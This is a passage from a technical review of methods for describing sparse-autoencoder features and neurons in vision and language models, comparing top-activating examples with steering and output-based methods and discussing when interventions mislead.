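In that other experiment, replacing outlines around the patches where a feature was active with a heatmap raised accuracy with top images from 67.0 to 70.6 per cent. Adding edits to the outlined images raised it by about the same amount, to 70.5 per cent.

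Gu and colleagues also scored the written descriptions with CLIP similarity and overlap, two of the measures that Ferrando and colleagues used. CLIP similarity was between 0.202 and 0.204 for all four kinds of evidence, and overlap was between 0.232 and 0.248. Neither score was consistently higher for the descriptions that led to better guesses. These measures may work for broad distinctions, such as between birds and branches, but they seem too coarse for finer ones, such as between feathers.

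### Does the edit change the intended feature?

An edited picture is useful evidence only if it contains more or less of the feature than it did before the edit. To check this, Gu and colleagues ran the decoded pictures through the encoder and SAE again and measured the feature's new activation. The first column below gives the share of edits that moved the activation in the intended direction. The second gives the share of cases in which every increase in edit strength raised the activation further. The third gives the average rank correlation between edit strength and activation.

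| Edited feature | Intended direction | Rose at every step | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch feature | 64.4% | 63.1% | 0.71 |
| Whole-image feature | 87.0% | 73.9% | 0.93 |

The edits are much less reliable for patch features, the kind that the guessing test used. The first two figures for them are close, which suggests that most features respond consistently in a given image, while about a third of cases hardly respond as intended at any strength. If the failures were scattered at random among the edits, far fewer than 63 per cent of cases would show a rise at every step.

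Some of these failures may happen before the edit. If the unedited reconstruction is missing a faint pattern, weakening the feature cannot reduce that pattern. In other cases, the decoder may produce a change that the encoder encodes as something else. Whole-image features may do better because each edit combines many patch features, so it matters less if one of them has no effect.

Gu and colleagues propose using this kind of agreement to train better SAEs and decoders. A simpler use would be to run each edited picture through the encoder again and discard it if the feature has not changed as intended. The guessing test had no such filter, so some of the edits given to the model were probably misleading. Filtered edits might help more than the unfiltered ones did on average.

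## What does intervention add for features in language models?

A language model's output is text, so researchers can observe a feature's effects without an image decoder or a second model to describe them. These effects often differ from what the top-activating examples suggest, and the best descriptions so far use both. But researchers can also learn much about a feature's effects from the model's weights, without intervening.

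### Swapping activations between sentences

In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* provided early evidence that top-activating examples are a poor guide to a neuron's effects. It tested explanations that Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, checking whether the model uses those neurons for the concepts named in the explanations.

The test copies activations from one sentence to another. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run it on "The year after 2000 is" and record the activations of the neurons that supposedly represent years. They then run the first sentence again with those activations in place of the original ones. If the neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neurons don't carry the year, at least for this task. The score is the share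 of sentence pairs in which the answer changes as predicted.

The study covered the 27 per cent of all explanations that were about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. The researchers selected the neurons with the best explanations for each concept, by GPT-4's own scoring, and swapped them all at once. On most tasks, this had about as much effect as swapping the same number of random neurons. Swapping neurons explained as responding to numbers had more effect than swapping random ones, but far less than swapping a third group, which the researchers chose for being active on the relevant words and inactive on others.

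The researchers chose that successful third group from activations alone, just as one chooses top examples. So activations can help identify the neurons that matter, and GPT-4's explanations lost much of this information. But the comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers used the test sentences themselves to choose the group.

Single neurons may also be the wrong unit. In the first layer, producing 80 per cent of the effect took the best-correlated 20 per cent of neurons, or hundreds of neurons. The researchers found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer.

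Even explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8 were often wrong about which inputs activated a neuron. On average, the neuron was active on 64 per cent of the test phrases that fitted its explanation, and the explanation fitted only half of the phrases that activated the neuron.

### Reading effects from the vocabulary

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then generated descriptions from a feature's effects. Their two methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, each produce a list of tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. A language model turns the list into a description.

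Both methods rely on how a language model chooses its next token. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares this total with a vector for every token in its vocabulary and gives each token a score, called a logit. A higher logit makes a token more likely.

VocabProj applies this last step directly to the feature:

**w** = W LayerNorm(**v**)

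Here **v** is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix of token vectors. The result **w** has one entry per token. For example, ignoring the rescaling, let **v** be (2, 1), and let the vectors for "war", "peace" and "table" be (1.5, 1), (−1, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.2). The entries are then 4, −1.5 and 0, so the feature promotes "war", suppresses "peace" and has no effect on "table". The explainer receives the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest entries.

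TokenChange runs the model on 32 random text excerpts of 32 tokens each, then runs it again with the feature's activation fixed at a high value *m*. For each token *t* in the vocabulary, it calculates

Δ(t) = average over all positions of [logit of t with the feature at m − logit of t without the change]

The explainer sees the 20 tokens at each end of this list, which may depend on the choice of *m*.

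Only TokenChange is an intervention. VocabProj never runs the model, so it misses how later layers respond to the feature. If an early feature for Paris led a later layer to promote "French", TokenChange could detect this, but VocabProj might not. Consistent with this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that VocabProj's descriptions predicted effects better in later layers than in early ones.

### Do output-based descriptions predict effects better?

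Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's strongest activation in each sentence was higher, on average, for the first five than for the other five. The output test was their three-way choice between sets of steered texts, where guessing succeeds 33 per cent of the time.

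They tested thousands of features, including SAE features from the residual stream and from the model's MLPs. An MLP is a block of neurons within a layer whose output is added to the residual stream. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. The last column is for single neurons, and the others are for SAE features. The 95 per cent intervals extend 1 to 3 percentage points either way.

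| Source of the description | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | Gemma 2 2B, MLP | Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| Top examples + VocabProj | 66.9 / 52.0 | 56.6 / 38.6 | 36.9 / 68.9 | 86.7 / 40.7 |
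| Top examples + TokenChange | 67.0 / 61.9 | 56.4 / 46.2 | 37.2 / 68.0 | 87.2 / 41.7 |
| All three, one description | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

For Gemma's MLP features, descriptions based on top-activating examples scored 35.1 on the output test, which is not clearly better than guessing, so a reader would learn almost nothing from them about how the features affect the output.

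Better use of the same examples doesn't seem to fix this. For the Llama neurons, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested a procedure that generates several candidate descriptions from the examples and keeps the one with the best simulation score. This raised the input score from 85.6 to 89.8, the highest in that column, but raised the output score only from 36.9 to 39.0.

Among the individual methods, top examples always did better on the input test, as the paper reports. The output-based methods did better on the output test with an exception, contrary to the paper's claim that they always do. For Llama's residual-stream features, top examples scored 71.8 on the output test, well above VocabProj and level with TokenChange.

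The input scores are not comparable between columns. An SAE feature is often inactive on all ten sentences, and then its description fails. A neuron nearly always has some activation, so even an irrelevant description would pass about half the time. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the Llama neurons and the SAE features.

### How much of the gain comes from intervening?

On their own, VocabProj and TokenChange did about equally well on the output test in three of the four columns, although only TokenChange intervenes. TokenChange was clearly ahead in the fourth, Llama's residual-stream features. It might have had a slight advantage, because both TokenChange and the output test fix the feature at a high activation. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from considering the output, with or without intervention.

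Intervention adds more when the explainer also has top examples. For Gemma's residual-stream features, adding TokenChange to the examples raised the output score by 12.7 points, compared with 2.8 for VocabProj. For Gemma's MLP features, the gains were 11.1 and 3.5 points. But in Llama the two additions gave nearly the same result, and both slightly lowered the output score for residual-stream features.

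Adding either list to the examples also raised the input score in every column, by up to ten points. This is probably because many features promote words similar to the ones that activate them, so the list helps the explainer identify which pattern in the examples matters. Steering seems to help in the same way when a vision model describes top-activating images.

The best way to combine the evidence depends on the test. A single description written from all the evidence does better on the input test, while three separate descriptions joined together do better on the output test. For Gemma's MLP features, the joined descriptions scored 31.6 on the input test, compared with 55.7 for the single ones. Perhaps the model that wrote the test sentences often followed the part of the description about the feature's effects, and so wrote sentences that don't activate the feature. In the output test,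 however, a judge choosing among steered texts can succeed if any one part of the description matches.

The two output-based methods together, without any examples, came within 3.5 points of top examples on the input test for Gemma's residual-stream features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore suggest them as a substitute that needs little compute, since VocabProj takes one matrix multiplication and TokenChange takes a couple of passes through the model. But the gap was 26 points for Gemma's MLP features and 13 for the Llama neurons.

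### When a feature's causes and effects differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two topics. Top examples alone would suggest a feature for business competition, and steering alone would suggest a feature for war. Either description would be misleading because it would correctly describe only the feature's inputs or only its effect on the output.

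A blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes a similar case, a feature whose most strongly activating words include "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral". The tokens it promotes include "week", "day" and "year". The feature seems to help the model write phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day".

To see how common such cases are, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two descriptions for each of 100 Gemma features, one from top examples and one from VocabProj:

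| Relation | Share | Example from top examples | Example from VocabProj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and fantasy | Genres in media, such as horror and suspense |
| Complementary | 23% | Political events and milestones | Units of time, such as days and months |
| VocabProj broader | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
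| Unrelated | 13% | Notable places, organizations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalization |

These shares are rough. With 100 features, a share of 23 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of about 16 to 32 per cent. The researchers also considered only descriptions that passed both the input and the output test, which probably left out many of the worst mismatches. The sorting also relied on judgement. In the bird example, birdwatching seems, if anything, narrower than bird species and wildlife.

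### Why output-based descriptions are sometimes broader

For almost a quarter of these features, the label from the output side was more general. Ferrando and colleagues make what sounds like the opposite claim about vision, recommending steering for finding low-level features such as textures.

The two findings may not conflict, because a low-level property need not be specific. If a feature responds to feathers and its top images all show ducks, "feathers" is both lower-level and broader than "duck", since all birds have feathers. In both kinds of model, top examples may lead the explainer to include details that happen to accompany the feature, and evidence from the output side may lead it to leave them out.

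The form of the evidence probably also contributes to the broader labels. VocabProj gives the explainer a list of single words without context, so the explainer is likely to name a theme that covers them. Top examples, by contrast, are full passages about a particular subject. In vision, the model describes a steered image in a sentence, which leaves room for details such as thin branches and dark berries. Replacing the word lists with steered text would show whether the broader labels come from the features or from the lists.

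A feature's causes and effects may also match less closely in a language model than in a vision model. Ferrando and colleagues steer a part of the model that represents what is in the picture, so the two should usually match. A feature in a language model helps predict what comes next, which may be quite different from what came before. For example, the word "war" can follow many different contexts, and a feature that makes it more likely may respond to only one of them.

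### Features that are easier to describe by their effects

Paulo and colleagues define an output feature as one whose effect on the output is easy to describe in words. For example, their feature for words about reputation has a simple effect, but its explanation from activating texts had a detection score of only 0.6.

They give a general reason to expect such features. To describe a feature's inputs, the explainer has to summarize everything the model computed before that point. As models become more capable, those computations may get harder to summarize, while the feature's effect may still be a simple change in which words the model outputs.

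To test this, Paulo and colleagues scored two explanations for each feature in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They used fuzzing to score the explanation based on activating texts, and the intervention score for the one based on interventions. The two scores had a slight negative correlation, so features that were harder to explain from their inputs tended to be slightly easier to explain from their effects.

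This supports using intervention on the features that top examples fail to explain, but the correlation was weak and came from layer 32 of 42. One would expect late layers to have the most output features, so the result might not hold earlier in the model.

The results of steering depend on a feature's direction as well as its description. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) found features by breaking down MLP activations into combinations of neurons that tend to be active together (*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*). They labelled these features from the inputs that activated them most, as others do with SAE features. They then steered the model with each feature and had GPT-4o mini rate how well the text expressed the label and how fluent it was. The new features scored higher than both SAE features and directions computed from labelled examples of a concept.

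A label from top examples can therefore predict a feature's effect quite well if the feature suits this kind of label. However, Shafran and colleagues tested each feature at seven steering strengths in both directions and kept the best result. Their method also produced only a few hundred features per layer, and these may represent broader concepts that are easier to put into words than those of a large SAE.

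### Reviving dead features

Output-based methods can describe a feature that has no top examples, since they need only its direction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this to look for inputs that would activate 1,850 dead features of Gemma 2 2B, meaning features that had never activated in Neuronpedia's data. For each one, they had a language model write 150 sentences from its VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions, and they made 1,450 more sequences by randomly combining tokens from the two lists. They counted a feature as revived if any of these inputs activated it.

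They revived 62 per cent of the residual-stream features but only 9.1 per cent of the MLP features. This fits the input scores, on which output-based descriptions did much worse for MLP features. The 62 per cent may be slightly too high, because it represents 491 features, which would be 53 per cent if half of the 1,850 features came from the residual stream, as the paper states.

In 73 per cent of the revivals, the input was a start-of-text marker followed by a single token, which is a very unusual text. Sentences written from the descriptions accounted for only 12 per cent. Most of the help therefore came from the token lists, and a feature that responds to one isolated word may still do nothing in ordinary text.

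The experiment also lacked a control. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some might have succeeded by chance. Testing each feature with the tokens selected for a different feature would show how much the token lists contributed.

Even so, the result is a reason not to dismiss features just because a dataset does not activate them. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65 per cent of the 34 million features were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with about 2 per cent in their SAE with a million features.

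### Models that describe features injected into them

A language model can also describe a feature without anyone compiling a list of tokens. Paulo and colleagues summarize a 2024 method in which a prompt asks the model what a placeholder word means. As the model reads the placeholder, the researchers insert the feature's direction into its activations, and the model's answer serves as the description. This approach builds on Patchscopes and SelfIE, which use a language model to put its own activations into words. The method is the closest equivalent in text to steering a vision model on a blank image.

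Untrained models do this unreliably, and their answers depend on how researchers ask, according to earlier work that *SAEVerbalizer* (August 2026) cites. Researchers have therefore begun to train models for the task. *SAEVerbalizer* adds the feature's direction **v** to the activation vector **h** at several positions in a fixed prompt:

**h**′ = **h** + α n **v** ÷ ‖**v**‖

Here *n* is the average length of the activation vectors at those positions, and α sets the strength of the injection. Dividing **v** by its length gives every feature's vector the same length, and multiplying by *n* scales the injected vector to the size of the existing activations. Training changes only the layers after the injection and rewards the model for producing the feature's existing label from Neuronpedia.

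The test was how often a judge model found that the new description agreed with the Neuronpedia label, for features not used in training. With 12,000 training examples, the results for the earliest and latest layers tested were:

| Explainer | Earliest layer tested | Latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 19.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.1% | 24.5% |

Larger models did much better, as with steering in vision. The decline in later layers may occur because fewer layers are left to turn the direction into words. Or later features may be more about output, so labels based on their inputs match their directions less well.

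The trained model can describe a new feature without examples, but its training labels came from top-activating examples, so it can learn their contextual bias. *SAEVerbalizer* trains only on labels that another model judged specific and consistent with the examples, but a biased label can pass this filter. The test also relies on such labels, so a description that corrected a wrong label would count as a disagreement.

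*SAEExplainer* (June 2026) goes further by adding feedback from the feature itself. After training on Neuronpedia labels, the model proposes several descriptions for each new feature. Another model writes texts from each description, and the researchers measure how strongly these activate the feature. Further training makes the model favour descriptions that led to strong activation over plausible ones that did not. The paper reports input and output tests based on those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, for two layers in each of three models. These are the averages over all six layers:

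| Source of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples, GPT-4o mini | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| Top examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.2% | 62.2% |
| Top examples, GPT-5 | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| Injected feature, Activation Oracles | 49.7% | 60.2% |
| Injected feature, *SAEExplainer* | 73.5% | 67.1% |

Using GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o mini to read the examples raised the input score by 13 points but the output score by only 3. This is further evidence that the examples limit how well an explainer can describe a feature's effects. Injecting the feature did not overcome this limit by itself. Activation Oracles, models that other researchers trained in 2025 to answer questions about injected activations, did no better on outputs than GPT-5 did with examples. *SAEExplainer* did better on both tests and had the highest output score in five of the six layers.

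*SAEExplainer*'s gain on the output test is surprising because the feedback concerned only inputs. Perhaps the feedback removed descriptions that were wrong about both inputs and outputs. But rewarding strong activation can also favour descriptions that are too narrow, since a description can earn a high reward by naming one powerful trigger. For example, its description of the feature for the Dart programming language lists a particular file, a class and two programming concepts. A text written from this description activated the feature at 135.5, well above the recorded maximum of 80.6, but the description may omit much of what activates the feature at ordinary levels.

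Training a model to explain features also changes what its answers are evidence of. When researchers steer an unmodified model, its output is an effect of the feature in that model. A trained explainer has learned to translate directions into labels, and *SAEExplainer* injects every feature after the second layer, regardless of which layer the feature comes from. The explainer's description is therefore a prediction about the feature, which researchers still need to check by intervening on the original model.

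Natural Language Autoencoders avoid borrowed labels. One model describes an activation vector in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description (*From Correlation to Cause*, 2026). Researchers train both models to reduce the reconstruction error, so the description has to contain information about the vector. The method describes whole activation vectors, which usually combine many features. The descriptions are readable and informative, but they include false claims about the text that produced the vector, which do not become less frequent with training.

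## When does an intervention give a misleading explanation?

Researchers check a feature's description by intervening on the original model, but an intervention can mislead too. The result depends on the input, the layer and positions where they intervene, how strongly they change the feature, and whether they change other features at the same time. The input alone can matter a great deal. For example, Gemma 3 27B described a bird when given a blank image, without any steering.

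### One feature at several strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, vary both the steering strength and what they add to the activations: one feature, several features or a random direction. Researchers who check a label by steering one feature at one typical strength test only one of these combinations.

The main example is an SAE feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top-activating examples included phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Its direction was then added at every token, at strengths from −1000 to +1000. For comparison, activation vectors at the feature's layer have an average length of about 1,577. At each strength, the model answered eight questions, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each.

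In the table, word variety is the ratio of different words to total words, relative to unsteered answers. An answer is intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and its own ratio is at least 0.6.

| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Word variety | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
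| +1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

Strengthening the feature removed the disclaimers, which should not have happened if the feature simply produced them. At +500, the model often answered in a contemplative voice instead, with sentences such as "I ponder on the nature of thought and the implications of self-examination." But only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, and most of the others repeated their own phrases. At +1000, the disclaimers disappeared because the text had broken down, so their absence is little evidence of what the feature means.

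A feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Its label also mentioned AI disclaimers, as well as comparisons to humans. Steering it to −200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent and raised the share written as "we" from 5.6 to 100 per cent. Word variety stayed at 0.98 of normal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the new voice as replacing the disclaimer, but every answer used "we" and 61 per cent still had a disclaimer, so the two must have occurred together in most answers.

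The top examples are less clearly at fault for the Qwen label. When the researchers gave the feature's four top examples to Claude Opus 4.7 without the original label, it described introspective reflection on personal thoughts both times and did not mention AI disclaimers. That description fits the contemplative voice quite well, so a better reading of the same examples might have predicted that voice. When given the steered answers, which included recipes and car repairs, Claude described a contemplative style "applied indiscriminately to any topic". The top examples could not show this because they were all answers to introspective questions, though examples from a broad collection of text might have.

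Nobody knows how often a second voice appears. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features with a rule fixed in advance, and the only one it flagged produced strings of repeated words. They don't take this as evidence that a second voice is rare, because Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the strengths that changed its style.

### Broken text that passes the usual checks

Studies of steering commonly use a few simple rules to detect broken text. The version that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined flags a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word six times in a row or repeats one character 21 times in a row. When they amplified three features together on practical tasks such as writing a recipe, these rules flagged none of the outputs, even though word variety had fallen to 35% of normal and none of the outputs were intact.

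Another common check measures how predictable the text is under the unsteered model. This can favour broken text, because a repeated phrase is easier to predict than a real change of style. The average negative log probability per token under the unsteered model was 6.8 times as high for the contemplative answers as for normal ones, but only 1.3 times as high for the repeated words from the feature that the screen flagged. A researcher who relied on this check would have kept the repeated words and discarded the contemplative answers, which were the more interesting result.

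Measuring word variety catches many of these failures, but the threshold for counting an answer as intact is somewhat arbitrary. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose it by inspection and did not compare it with human ratings.

### Several features at once

Changing one feature at a time can also hide what the features do together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. At −500, suppressing any one of them left the practical tasks intact, but suppressing all three ruined them. A recipe for tomato soup kept its layout but contained invented codes such as "Vc. 100+", and an explanation of a car engine kept repeating "high-pressure".

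The researchers conclude that the three features can substitute for one another, so removing one has little effect while the others remain. However, suppressing all three also changes the activations more than suppressing one. The three directions are nearly perpendicular, and their sum has a length of 1.91, so suppressing all three at −500 moves the activations by about 955. A fairer comparison is with one feature at −1000, or with random directions of the same length. The last row of the table shows five other sets of three features, which they matched to the original set for total length.

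| What they changed | Outputs with invented codes | Flagged by the usual rules | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three features, −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| The philosophy feature alone, −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions, −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three, −500 | 0 of 360 (0%) | 8.3–54.2% | 0.30–1.17 |

Changes in random directions reduced word variety as much as changing the single feature did, but they usually altered the content of the task while leaving it recognizable. The kind of damage therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

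The evidence that the features matter jointly is weaker. The 95 per cent intervals overlap slightly, at 4.8 to 18.7 per cent for three features and 0.2 to 6.0 per cent for one. Four of the seven outputs with codes answered the same recipe prompt, so they are not independent. Each feature alone also ruined the engine explanation at −1000, which suggests that some of the damage came from the total strength.

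In Llama 3.1 8B, intervention strength seems to explain most of the difference in damage between suppressing three features and suppressing one. Suppressing three features damaged 20.8 per cent of the practical tasks by the usual rules, while suppressing one of them at the same strength setting damaged none. Increasing the single feature's strength to match the total change from suppressing all three damaged 12.5 per cent. With only 24 outputs in each condition, that is not clearly different from 20.8 per cent. Interventions along random directions of matched size damaged none of 120 outputs.

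These findings come from three fairly small models and a few features about how chatbots talk about themselves. Two of the three SAEs were trained on an earlier version of the model, before it was trained to chat.

### Activations that no ordinary input produces

Strong steering can push a network into states it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions do this. Even replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction shifts their distribution. The shift is harmless to many conclusions if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs do not.

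Grant and colleagues illustrate the danger with a tiny network. Four activations *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* feed three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network chooses class A if the sum of the units is positive, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs. To change the network's choice from B to A, a researcher adds the difference between the two class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

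| Activations | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering makes the network output A for both B inputs. The first output changes only because of u₃, which the network never uses to recognize a natural A, while the second changes through u₁, which it does use. The outputs alone don't show this difference, so the experiment looks like a complete success.

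Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) tested whether researchers could detect misleading successes in real language models, where an intervention produces the expected result by activating a pathway that is otherwise inactive. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but some interventions activated them. Measuring how far the altered activations were from normal ones did not identify the misleading successes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

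Liu and Chen used a better test, repeating each intervention while keeping the activity of later neurons within the range seen when the model gives the same answer naturally. If the answer then lost much of its support, it had depended on abnormal activity. In models without planted pathways, this test flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions of the standard kinds.

However, the test caught at most 2.6 per cent of the misleading successes when the neurons in the planted pathway each stayed within their normal range and only the combination of their activations was unusual. Liu and Chen's figures may not apply to SAE features, because they come from tests on replaced activations and differences between class averages.

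The position of the intervention also mattered. In one model, Liu and Chen searched for directions that changed a verb between singular and plural, excluding the most obvious candidates. About 30 per cent of the successes depended on abnormal activity, and all of these involved changes at the last token of the prompt.

Image edits are another source of error. About a third of Gu and colleagues' edits to patch features failed to move the feature in the intended direction.

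### Features that predict but do not control

A feature can be a reliable sign that something is in an image and still have little effect when researchers change it. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many features in CLIP have a concentrated effect on its output. They set a feature's activation to 150 on every patch and compared the probabilities that CLIP assigned to about 5,000 words before and after. The steerability score is

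S = average over images of Σᵥ [p′(v) − p(v)]²

where p(v) and p′(v) are the probabilities of word *v* without and with steering. If steering moves nearly all the probability onto one new word, the score is about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten words, the score is about 0.1.

In one late layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features (11 per cent) were steerable at a threshold of 0.1. Joseph and colleagues give a typical range of 10 to 15 per cent for the deeper layers. About 100 of the 1,322 moved essentially all the probability onto a single concept.

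The other features may still have an effect. For example, a feature that spread the probability evenly over 20 kinds of bird would score about 0.05 and fail the threshold, even though "birds" would describe its effect well. Joseph and colleagues add that some features may work only in combination with others, and that their word list may lack the right term. But some features had little or no visible effect even at full strength.

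Language models have a similar gap between prediction and control. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues steered four models on open-ended prompts in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) and found that success varied widely between features and models. On simple topics, directions taken from the model's output vocabulary worked better than SAE features. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that wrong SAE labels are partly responsible.

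An intervention may fail to produce the expected effect for at least two reasons. The feature may have no effect, or it may have an effect that its label does not mention. For example, strengthening the feature labeled as business competition makes the model write about war, and a researcher who counted only mentions of business would miss this.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

An intervention can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on many inputs. Suppose steering raises a model's preference for an answer by 2 on 60 of 100 inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other 40. A researcher who looks only at the average change, +0.8, can't tell that the preference fell on 40 of the inputs.

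In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found effects of this kind in two chat models. They used 40 datasets of two-choice questions, mostly about a model's opinions or personality. For each dataset, they calculated the average difference between the activations for the two answers, then added multiples of it to the model's activations as it answered new questions. In several datasets, this had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

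Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was "A", and others when it was "B", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the data. Describing such a vector as "self-awareness", for example, would leave out that its effect also depends on the position of an answer.

Stronger steering does not solve this. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. Extreme strengths almost always moved the measured preference, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

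It may be possible to predict which steering vectors will be unreliable. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets and found that steering worked more consistently when the activation differences of individual examples pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the activations for the two answers were well separated along the vector.

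These studies used vectors from labelled examples rather than SAE features, but averaging can cause the same problem in automatic explanations. TokenChange, for instance, averages a feature's effect over about a thousand token positions. If a feature promotes a word in some contexts and suppresses it in others, the word may not appear in the explainer's list.

### Do the features belong to the model or the data?

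An SAE feature may describe the data better than it describes the model. An SAE's training objective doesn't depend on how later layers use its features. Activations also preserve regularities in the inputs that the model never uses, and the SAE may learn features for these.

Suppose a model's inputs are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could learn separate features for colour and shape, with two active for each object. Or it could learn one feature for each of the four combinations, with only one active for each object. The SAE's training penalises active features, so it favours the four combinations, even though the model does not treat a blue square as a unit.

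Steering might not reveal that a feature for blue squares combines a colour and a shape that the model represents separately. Adding the feature would add both blue and square, so the model would describe a blue square. That description would be correct about the feature's effect but wrong about how the model represents its input. To detect the error, researchers would have to change colour without changing shape and see which later computations respond.

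Random controls give this objection some support. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs but kept their decoder directions close to random ones. These SAEs explained as much of the variance in the activations as ordinary ReLU SAEs, and only 6 per cent less than unrestricted SAEs of their own type. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own units. Clear top examples are also weak evidence, because random directions in BERT had them too.

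But features still differ from random directions. Random directions did a different kind of damage in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's grid, and produced useless descriptions in Ferrando and colleagues' vision experiment. A feature can have specific effects without being one of the units in which the model computes. Knowing those effects may be enough for someone who only wants to predict what happens when the feature changes.

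### Smaller changes and better-chosen features

An intervention can stay closer to normal conditions by adjusting a feature that is already active on an ordinary input. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) built a tool for CLIP that multiplies a feature's activation on a photograph by any number from zero to two, so an inactive feature stays inactive, as it does with Gu and colleagues' image edits.

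Eight machine learning practitioners used the tool to investigate two errors, one caused by words written on an image and the other by gender bias. All eight corrected both errors, but some had not identified the error or the feature responsible. A successful correction therefore does not prove that the explanation behind it is right. Participants also worried that a correction might have side effects or fail on other images.

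Small changes cannot show what a dead feature would do, and their effects may be too weak to describe. Stronger steering is still useful in these cases if researchers try several strengths and include matched controls.

Choosing features more carefully also helps. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled SAE features in Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They compared how often each feature was active in a post with whether the post had a certain tag. They included posts without the tag, which penalizes labels that merely accompany the real cause of a feature's activation. They then kept up to 50 of the best matches for each site.

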